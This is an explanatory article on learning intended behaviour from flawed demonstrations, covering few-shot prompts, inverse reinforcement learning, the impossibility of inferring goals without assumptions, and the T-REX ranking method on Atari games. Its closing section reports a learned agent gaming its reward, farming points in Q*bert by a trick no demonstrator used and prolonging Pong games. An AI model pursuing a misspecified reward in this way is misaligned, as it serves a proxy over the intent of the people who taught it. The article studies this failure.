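# Inferring Intended Behaviour from Flawed Demonstrations Given in Context

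## What can a learner do with an example that contains a mistake?

Learning from demonstration means showing a machine what to do. A person works through a task one or more times, and the machine has to use the record to produce the behaviour the person wants in situations the record does not cover. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) explains that the approach is most attractive when somebody can demonstrate the ideal behaviour but nobody can script it or express it as a quantity to maximise. Roboticists developed the idea, and people now do much the same with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They put a few worked examples, also called demonstrations, in front of a request. People make mistakes in their examples, and a learner can either reproduce those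 mistakes or try to work out and carry out the demonstrator's intent, meaning the task or goal the demonstrator had in mind.

The two prompts below illustrate the difficulty. A prompt is the text a language model reads before it answers, and each of these contains four completed additions and a fifth left open.

| Line in the prompt | Version with one answer too high | Version with every answer too high |
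|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 gives | 8 | 9 |
| 12, 7 gives | 20 | 20 |
| 21, 6 gives | 27 | 28 |
| 14, 9 gives | 23 | 24 |
| 16, 5 gives | ? | ? |

Twelve and seven make 19, so "12, 7 gives 20" is one too high in both versions. If the other three sums are right, most readers would treat the 20 as a careless mistake and answer 21. If every sum is one too high, 22 seems at least as good an answer. The writer may be miscounting, but may also want the extra one. For example, a straight fence with 12 sections and then 7 more needs 20 posts, and if the writer is counting fence posts, 22 is the correct answer to the last line. Probability theory can address how many wrong answers should move a reader from one view to the other.

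The comma leaves the operation unnamed, so the answers are the only evidence of what the writer wants. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models a similar puzzle with a plus sign, where the symbol and the answers contradict each other: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=? They expected 7 from a model that picks up the extra one and 6 from a model that sticks to arithmetic. They also kept the answer to the test sum out of the examples, so that no model could succeed by repeating a number from them. "Copying an error" can mean repeating a particular wrong answer or applying the pattern of the error to a new case, and this precaution rules out the first.

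Suppose the writer of the addition prompt wanted plain sums. Given "16, 5", a learner may copy the error and answer 22, or do the intended task and answer 21. It may also draw a broader, wrong conclusion about the writer's intent, such as that the writer wants false answers, and reply 35. Unlike copying, this third response produces errors that no example showed. Such a conclusion can also go unnoticed for a while. In the version with a single wrong answer, the rule "add, but raise any total ending in 9 to the next ten" fits all four lines. A learner that adopted it would answer 21 here and make a mistake only when a later total ended in 9.

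The answer alone doesn't show how the learner handled the mistake. A learner that replies 21 may have worked out what the writer intended, or it may have ignored the examples and added the numbers out of habit. One that replies 22 may have copied the examples blindly or made a sound inference about fence posts.

### Examples in a prompt

*In-Context Learning*, a survey for AI alignment researchers, quotes Hoogland and colleagues' definition of in-context learning as "the ability to improve performance on new tasks without changing weights". Weights are the numbers in a language model that training sets, and in-context learning lets the model adapt to a task from material in its input instead. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, sorts prompts by how many demonstrations they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several,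 which give the model a pattern from inputs to outputs. The addition prompt is a few-shot prompt with no instruction.

The practice of giving a model demonstrations in context goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The researchers specified every task and demonstration as plain text and did no further training. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task.

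A prompt holds few examples compared with a training set, so each one has more influence. In the addition prompt, for instance, one bad line is a quarter of the evidence. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) gives the small number of examples as a reason why their quality matters so much. The model has to identify the task from them, and it may also have to learn a pairing of inputs and outputs it has never seen.

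How much harm the wrong sum "12, 7 gives 20" should do depends on what in-context learning is, and the alignment survey describes rival accounts. In one, the model matches the examples to a task it already learned in training. The wrong sum should then do little harm, since it still looks a good deal like addition. In another, the model runs something like a learning algorithm as it processes the prompt, and the wrong sum is a data point like the rest.

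### Examples for a robot

Robotics has its own terms for learning from examples, and one case can illustrate most of them. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes a robot arm learning to play air hockey. A person steers the arm, sometimes hitting the puck and sometimes missing it, and the robot records each situation and the action the person chose in it.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For the hockey arm, the situation is an image of the table and the position of the arm's joints and hand, and the action is a speed for each joint. The robot's task is to learn a good policy.

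A *reward function* scores situations or actions by how well they serve the goal. One for air hockey might give a point for each hit and nothing for a miss. A robot can use such a function to improve by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy so that, given a recorded situation, it is likely to output the action the demonstrator took. The method needs no knowledge of how the table or the puck behaves, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) counts among its advantages. But if the player sometimes misses, a policy that copies the player faithfully will sometimes miss too.

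*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a demonstrator's behaviour to estimate the reward function the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains a policy to score well on it. For the hockey arm, the method would try to infer the goal of hitting the puck from the recordings instead of memorising the strokes. More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them.

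One of those assumptions, in the standard set-up that Zare and colleagues describe, is that the demonstrator acts optimally. A robot that takes this literally has to treat the misses as optimal too, so it will look for a reward function under which it is good to miss the puck now and then. This is the same kind of broad, wrong conclusion as in the addition prompt. A method that allows for a fallible player can instead count the misses as failed attempts to hit.

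Sagheb and Losey put the gap between intent and behaviour into a formula:

a = a* + ε

Here a is the action the person demonstrated, a* is the action they meant to show, and ε is the error, drawn from an unknown distribution that may vary between situations. An ideal clone would learn from a*, but the recording contains only a. The addition prompt has the same structure. The reader sees 20 and cannot tell from that line alone whether a* = 19 with an error of 1 or a* = 20 with no error.

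### Kinds of flaw

How a learner should handle a mistake depends on its source. A *slip* is an occasional error that the same demonstrator would usually not repeat. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives pressing the wrong button and reading the wrong gauge as examples. Slips happen in familiar work that people do without much concentration, so HSE warns that training will not eliminate them. They are the easy case for a learner because further examples from the same person will mostly be right, and the occasional wrong one will stand out.

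A *systematic error* comes out the same way each time, so further examples from the same person do not help. The classic evidence comes from school arithmetic. Brown and Van Lehn, who borrowed the programmers' word "bugs" for such errors, worked with diagnostic programs that had analysed thousands of pupils' work, and their group compiled a long catalogue of subtraction bugs. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 52 − 37 with 25, and will make the same kind of error whenever a problem requires borrowing. A learner that follows the majority of this pupil's answers will learn the bug. The pupil intended to subtract and would defend the answer, believing that this is how subtraction is done.

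Errors from limited skill are different again, because the demonstrator knows what should happen but cannot make it happen. A novice at the hockey table, for example, moves the arm to the puck by a long detour. Some of the resulting error is scatter, which behaves like a series of slips, and some is bias. If the joystick responds late, everyone may overshoot in the same direction. Unlike the pupil with the bug, the novice would immediately call the detour a mistake if asked about it afterwards.

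Some oddities in a demonstration only look like flaws. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, point out that a robot may put an object in the right place and still get the task wrong, because the task required it to hold the object by the handle. A learner that corrected an awkward grip in the demonstration would lose part of the instruction. The extra one in the fence-post sums also looks like a mistake but is intended.

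What HSE calls "violations" are hard to class as either errors or requirements. They are deliberate departures from a procedure, seldom malicious and usually made to get a job done efficiently. A worker who demonstrates a job with the usual shortcut intends to take it, but whoever wrote the procedure did not want it taken. Whether a learner should keep the shortcut depends on whose intent the learner is supposed to serve.

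These distinctions are less useful because errors don't come labelled. Savi, Deonovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Systematic Errors to Personalize Recommendations in Single Digit Multiplication and Beyond*, discuss a child who writes 9 × 9 = 18. The child may have added instead of multiplying, worked out 81 and reversed the digits (easy to do in Dutch, where 81 is pronounced "one-and-eighty"), remembered the answer to 2 × 9, or simply slipped. Savi and colleagues use fourteen categories of error, such as "Miss 1" for answers that are off by one. For every single-digit multiplication problem, at least twelve of the fourteen could apply.

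Several errors make the cause easier to identify than one does. If the same child also writes 7 × 6 = 13 and 8 × 3 = 11, by far the most likely explanation is that the child is adding, since neither 13 nor 11 is the right answer reversed or the answer to another problem in the tables from 2 to 9. Savi and colleagues base their diagnostic model on this principle. The model links each error to all its possible causes and favours causes that connect to many of a child's errors.

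### Where the flawed examples come from

Roboticists met this problem first because people are poor at steering robot arms. Ravichandar and colleagues describe three ways of giving a robot a demonstration. In the first, the teacher moves the arm by hand, so the quality of the recording depends on the teacher's dexterity, and even experts' recordings often need smoothing. This method is harder still when the arm has a many-jointed hand, because operators struggle to move so many joints at once (*ExoStart*, 2025). In the second, the teacher does the task with their own body while the robot observes. This is easy for the teacher, but someone then has to translate human movements into movements the robot can make. In the third, the teacher drives the robot from a distance, for example with a joystick.

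*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) shows what is involved in driving a robot arm that helps people with physical disabilities eat. The arm can move in seven independent ways and the joystick in two, so the user has to switch between modes, each of which gives the joystick control of a different pair of movements. To cut off a piece of tofu and pick it up, the user lines the fork up above it in one mode, tilts the fork in a second, lowers it in a third, returns to the second to set the fork upright, and returns to the third to stab the tofu. One bite takes four mode changes, even if the user never has to correct anything. A recording of this will contain pauses, detours and overshoots that no one would want a robot to learn.

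Zare and colleagues say that throwing away bad recordings is often impractical, because someone has to watch and judge them. This is harder with the large collections that robot learning now relies on, since they pool the work of many people of very different ability. Sagheb and Losey add that recording again may be impossible when the data came from remote users or passive collection.

Anyone who can type can write an example for a language model, so the flaws come from sources other than trouble with steering. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) observe in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that the examples people put in prompts naturally contain noise and contradict one another. Much of what a model reads was also never meant as a demonstration. A company that pastes in last year's customer-service transcripts to convey a tone of voice also pastes in the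 mistakes in them.

Models also read their own earlier work. An agent is a model that acts in steps by calling software tools, and each call and its result usually become part of the text the model reads before the next step. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compares several versions of this record for small models acting as agents. The standard version keeps a failed call word for word, and an alternative deletes it. A failed call left in the record looks much like an example of how to make a call. The record may also contain an error message, which the reader of "12, 7 gives 20" doesn't get, but the model may not use it.

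The same researchers lost a full run because of a demonstration that contained no error. They had added a short example, written as a two-turn dialogue, to show the models how to format a reply. The models copied the speaker label "you:" into their own replies, and the software that read the replies rejected them.

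## Can intent be recovered from flawed behaviour at all?

Savi and colleagues could diagnose the child who wrote 9 × 9 = 18 because they already knew the goal was to multiply. A robot watching a person usually has to work out the goal and the errors together from the same recording. For example, a miss at air hockey is an error only if the player was trying to hit the puck.

### Treating mistakes as noise

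The usual way to allow for mistakes in inverse reinforcement learning is to assume that people choose better behaviour more often than worse behaviour. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × return)

The return is the total reward from the behaviour, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant in *Human irrationality*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices get closer to perfect.

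Suppose a person can walk to work by the river, which is worth 2 to them, or over the hill, which is worth 1. At β = 1 the two routes have weights of e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the person takes the river route 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% of the time. At β = 5 they take it over 99% of the time.

An observer can also use the formula to infer preferences from choices. Suppose the observer knows that one route is worth 2 and the other 1, but not which is which, and starts with even odds. At β = 1, each trip by the river multiplies the odds that the person prefers the river by e, or about 2.7, and each trip over the hill divides them by the same amount. After nine river trips and one hill trip, the odds are e⁸, or roughly 3,000 to 1, in favour of the river, so the hill trip hardly affects the conclusion.

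Now suppose the person prefers the river but wrongly believes that the path has flooded, and so takes the hill every day. After five days the observer puts the odds at 148 to 1 that the person prefers the hill, and after ten days at 22,000 to 1. Watching for longer makes the observer more certain of something false, because noisy rationality models mistakes as random and this person makes the same one every day. A higher β makes this worse. At β = 5, the observer reaches 148 to 1 after a single trip.

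*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that attributes the smoking to preference may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A model that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish this explanation from the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

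An obvious repair is to stop assuming how people err, and to infer the errors from behaviour along with the goal.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this repair cannot work by itself. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

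Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output that policy whatever the reward function is. The result is trivial, as they say, but it holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

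Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the demonstrator is perfect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "shaping" term, which gives a bonus for reaching a place and takes it back on leaving. This term does not affect choices, so it is harmless in the original setting. Unknown irrationality creates a far worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a learner does, some goal remains possible under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

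The pupil with the subtraction bug, who answers 52 − 37 with 25, is an example of this problem. The table lists the sensible explanation for this behaviour and four other explanations.

| Explanation | What the pupil wants | How the pupil gets from wants to answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Correct differences | Tries to subtract, but with the bug |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Writes these particular answers whatever the goal |
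| Greedy | To write exactly these answers | Writes whatever scores highest at once |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these answers | Writes whatever scores lowest at once |
| Reversed | Incorrect differences | Turns the goal upside down, then pursues it with the bug |

All five explanations give 25 here, and they agree on every other subtraction the pupil could meet. The choice between them matters only to someone who wants to help the pupil. A tutor would teach the pupil to borrow if they believed the sensible explanation, but would not intervene if they believed the greedy one.

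Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations *degenerate*, because each explains all the behaviour through either the planner or the reward function and leaves the other trivial. These explanations look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler theories to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that Occam's razor fails here.

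In this argument, a simpler explanation is one that a shorter computer program can write out. A very short instruction is enough to apply a planner to a reward function and get the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are hardly longer than that description. The indifferent one adds "do this whatever the goal", and the greedy one adds "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", so both are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, one on the planner and one on the reward function, so simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite either.

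Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because a sensible account of a real person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational, so any particular account contains information that the behaviour does not. This argument is informal, and they call it a conjecture. Their conclusion depends little on it, because even if it is false, the sensible explanation is at best as simple as the degenerate ones.

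Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could make the sensible explanation the shortest by inventing a language in which it is a single character. The proof excludes such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a reward function, have short programs. Inventing such a language would also require already knowing the right answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Nor does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but other bad ones could meet whatever ratio of complexity the rule required.

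### Putting assumptions back

People infer one another's goals from flawed behaviour all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. In a related account from cognitive science, an observer has a model of how people plan and runs it in reverse to infer the mental states behind an action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this account to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes that early version as inference over a model of *rational* action, so it too needs some addition before it can deal with bias.

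Evans and colleagues made such an addition with a model that includes false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available now. In one version, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Then $110 in 31 days (110/32 ≈ 3.4) beats $100 in 30 days (100/31 ≈ 3.2), but after 30 days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow (110/2 = 55). Only some people foresee this change of mind. Given a person's behaviour, the program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise.

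Their test case is a person choosing somewhere to eat. In two of three episodes, the person ends up at a donut shop. In the other, they reach a vegetarian café by a detour that avoids passing a donut shop on the shorter route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues treats the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

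Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. They present this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. It does show that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most is what they value most. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better support. The participants already had evidence that the person liked the café, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

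This approach requires somebody to list the possible biases in advance. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because of the impossibility result, they had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough, since the reversed explanation also satisfies this assumption. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator's goal is known in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then let it adapt to the demonstrations.

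The test used twelve simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, some prone to temptation, and half also chose their moves with some randomness. The score was the share of the available reward that an agent collected when it pursued the inferred goal.

| How the network got its model of the demonstrator | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% |
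| Assumed to be noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with neither | 3% |

The last row is the result one would expect from the theorem. Without known goals or a starting point near optimality, the network predicted the demonstrators' moves at least as well as the other versions did, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless.

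Shah and colleagues found that an exact planning algorithm, used in place of the learned network, reached 98% with an optimal demonstrator, against about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm fell to 9% when the demonstrator was noisy but otherwise unbiased, and it averaged 72% over all twelve demonstrators, well below the learned planners. However, every demonstrator was a simulation with one well-defined bias, and real people may not plan in the same way from one task to the next.

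Chan and colleagues argue that a demonstrator's irrationality can even make the goal *easier* to infer. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars however much they like speed, so watching them doesn't reveal the goal. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. An observer learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver about which of four possible goals the driver had, but watching the most short-sighted driver gave about as much information as narrowing the four goals to two.

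Ordinary noise can be informative in the same way. A perfect chooser takes the river every time, whether it is worth 2 or 1.5 against the hill's 1. At β = 1, a noisy chooser takes it 73% of the time when it is worth 2 and 62% when it is worth 1.5, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from the frequencies. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a similar effect for yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information, where greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another.

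These benefits depend on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues also compared each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference harder, so their results show that irrationality can help, not that it usually does.

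### How wrong can the assumptions be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this for the standard models, given unlimited data. If an observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and this is wrong in any way, there is no guarantee that the inferred intent is right.

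Intent is easier to recover under noisy rationality. An observer who assumes the wrong value of β will misjudge how much better one route is than another, but will still rank them correctly. For example, if the walker takes the river 73% of the time, an observer who assumes β = 5 will put the difference between the routes at 0.2 instead of 1. Even if the noise doesn't follow the formula, the observer will identify the best behaviour as long as, in every situation, the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally.

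This condition gives a mathematical basis to the difference between slips and systematic errors. An air hockey player who usually hits the puck can meet it, but the pupil with the subtraction bug does not, because he or she usually gets problems that require borrowing wrong.

None of the standard models can tolerate a mistake about how the world responds to actions, or about the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, but two years later they proved that this is not guaranteed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why with a small example, to which this report adds numbers.

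A traveller can go from home to the market directly or by way of a bridge. Any reward function for these journeys can be turned into a second one by adding 90 for reaching the bridge and subtracting 100 from the step between the bridge and the market. If the traveller's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 and cancels the bonus, so both reward functions lead to the same choices. At 0.95 the loss counts as 95, so the bridge route is worth 5 less under the second reward function. If the bonus is 9,000 and the loss 10,000, the difference is 500, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases and has to give the same answer, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them. The error can be just as large when the assumed discount factor is closer to the true one, because the bonus and loss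 can be made larger.

This result is compatible with the finding that a roughly correct model of bias is often good enough, because the two use different standards of success. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so one strange pair breaks it. Chan and colleagues measured average performance with a short list of candidate goals, 64 in their random test environments, which did not include a bonus of 9,000 for crossing a bridge. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one stays in. A learner that can rule out absurd goals in advance is therefore in a much better position than the theorems suggest. The warning still applies when the list of plausible goals is long, as it is for most of what people want.

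### What gets round the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot recover a goal from behaviour alone, with no restriction on how the person might be going wrong. More demonstrations or a more powerful learner would not change this. A learner can still predict what a person will do next, since all the competing explanations make the same predictions, and can still infer goals with the help of assumptions. For example, the reader who answers 21 in the addition prompt assumes that people who write out sums generally want them to be right, which no list of sums could have established.

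Information from outside the behaviour can also help. Tasks with known goals, as in the experiments with learned planners, show how a person errs. Someone can also rank demonstrations from worse to better.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The limit rules out every reward function under which that demonstrator would be doing worse than stated. Each new demonstrator can rule out more, and Kim and colleagues prove that the process can identify the optimal behaviour even if nobody demonstrates anything close to it. The demonstrators must together rule out every seriously wrong reward function, and the limits that do so must be nearly exact. If a stated limit is too strict, the method may rule out the true reward function. No limit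 can rule out a reward function that scores everything equally, because it makes all behaviour optimal, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid choosing it.

It can also help to know that a demonstrator is improving. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's latest choice, but can't in general learn the full reward function, including how much worse the rejected options were.

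The last source is the process that produced the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she is winning, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. They would still have to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it.

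## How can a robot do better than the people who taught it?

A robot arm can move faster and more precisely than the person steering it, so a robot that knew what its teacher was trying to do could often do it better. Behavioural cloning makes little use of this advantage. A clone that learns an air hockey player's average stroke may do slightly better than the player if the player misses equally often to the left and right, but it will reproduce every error that always goes the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning is usually limited in the same way, because it looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, and a robot that pursues such a function will tend to stay close to the demonstrations.

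To do better than its teachers, a robot needs information that distinguishes their errors from their intent, because behaviour alone is compatible with any goal. Researchers have used rankings of the demonstrations, records of who gave each one and labels on failed attempts. Sometimes they have simply assumed that the teacher was at least somewhat competent.

### Learning from a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that needs someone to rank the demonstrations from worst to best. That person does not have to explain the ranking or say how much better one demonstration is than another. T-REX also does not need a record of the demonstrator's actions, only of the situations the demonstrator passed through, such as the successive screens of a video game.

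The method starts by training a neural network to give every situation s a score, r(s). Adding up the scores of all the situations in demonstration i gives its predicted return, R_i. For a pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the network's predicted probability of that order is

P(j above i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

and training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

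L = −Σ log P(j above i)

where the sum runs over all such pairs. Suppose the network predicts a return of 1 for the worse demonstration and 3 for the better one. It then gives the correct order a probability of 0.88, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. With the two predictions swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13. A network that scores everything equally gives each order a probability of one half and pays 0.69 for every pair, so T-REX has no use for the empty reward function that Kim and colleagues needed extra rules to avoid.

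The probability formula is again noisy rationality with β = 1, but it now describes the person who ranks the demonstrations instead of the person who gives them. So the ranking can help even if the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, as long as some attempts go better than others and the ranker can tell which.

Once the network has learned a reward function, T-REX uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores well on it. At this stage, the robot can become better than its teachers. For example, three air hockey recordings might show one, three and five hits, and be ranked in that order. A network that learns to reward each hit will predict a higher return for a game with twenty hits, even though none of the recordings shows one, and reinforcement learning will search for a policy that gets twenty. The weakness of the method is that the network may also reward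 anything else that increases along the ranking. If the better players also played longer games, the network might learn to reward length.

A ranking of twelve demonstrations contains only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network. Brown and colleagues cut short clips from the demonstrations and trained on thousands of pairs of clips, giving each clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good stretch. In most of the video games, the clip from the better game never started earlier than the clip it was paired with, which pushed the network towards rewarding progress through the game. The researchers also hid the score and the number of remaining lives so that the network could not use them to predict which clip ranked higher.

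A ranking also helps when circumstances change. Suppose the walker who always goes to work by the river could also take a third route, along a motorway. The walker's behaviour shows that the river is best, but an observer could believe that the hill and the motorway are equally bad. If the river floods, this observer has no basis for choosing between them. A person who ranks one trip by each route supplies the missing information. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) makes this argument with a similar three-way choice. It also shows, for reward functions that are weighted sums of features and under some simplifying assumptions, that each correct comparison of two random attempts halves the remaining set of wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would leave less than 1% of the original set.

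### Twelve poor games of Breakout

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations for each. The demonstrators were computer players taken from early stages of their training. In one version of the test, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In another, crowdworkers who had not played the games watched pairs of demonstrations side by side and picked the better one. Each pair received six judgements, and the researchers used the most common answer, dropping ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about.

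| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | T-REX with crowdworkers' ranking | Crowdworkers' pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q∗bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
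| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A version of behavioural cloning that also works without recorded actions scored below the demonstrators' average in every game. The T-REX figures come from the best of three training runs, so a single run would probably score lower.

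The demonstrations were also easy to beat. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with thousands of human judgements used demonstrations that were on average 38 times better. T-REX scored zero on Hero, where the player navigates a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Brown and colleagues attributed this to the game's complexity and to a learned reward function that did not carry over to better play.

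Mistakes in the ranking did less harm than one might expect. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated rankings with up to about 15% of the pairs reversed. The crowdworkers got between 12% and 41% of the pairs wrong, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It succeeded in Beam Rider with 37% of the pairs wrong, yet fell below the best demonstration in Pong with only 20% wrong. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well T-REX will perform, and which pairs the rankers confuse probably matters more.

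Results were similar with human demonstrations. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on demonstrations by novices, ranked by their true scores, and it beat the best novice in three games out of five. In Video Pinball it scored 20,000, while the best novice scored 4,210. It lost at Ms Pacman and scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, two more games with mazes and competing objectives.

T-REX doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations if the demonstrator is learning. In the tests with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ordered the demonstrations by when the learner produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. In most of the tests, the resulting policies were about as good as those trained on the true ranking. The assumption resembles the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues make about a person who is still finding out what they like, but T-REX uses the improvement to learn what makes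 one attempt better than another, so it can do better than the learner's latest attempt.

### What the score leaves out

The largest improvement in the table is also the least convincing evidence that T-REX recovered the demonstrators' intent. In Q∗bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while a snake called Coily gives chase. T-REX scored forty times as much as the best demonstration because it found a way to make Coily jump off the edge, which earns points, and repeated it. No demonstrator had done this. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward function did not match the true scores of better games well, so reinforcement learning had come across the trick while optimising a reward function that was largely wrong.

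The trick served the demonstrators well if they wanted points by any means, but not if they wanted the pyramid cleared, and the score doesn't show which they wanted. The researchers could check T-REX only because an Atari game keeps score. There would be no such check on a household robot that found an equally unexpected way to satisfy its learned reward function.

Pong is a second example. A result of −2 means the robot player still lost, but by two points instead of six. According to Brown and colleagues, the network had learned to rate long games without a decisive result more highly. It learned this from the demonstrations, in which the better of two losing players presumably held out for longer. Pong counts as one of the seven successes because a player who prolongs a game also loses by less.

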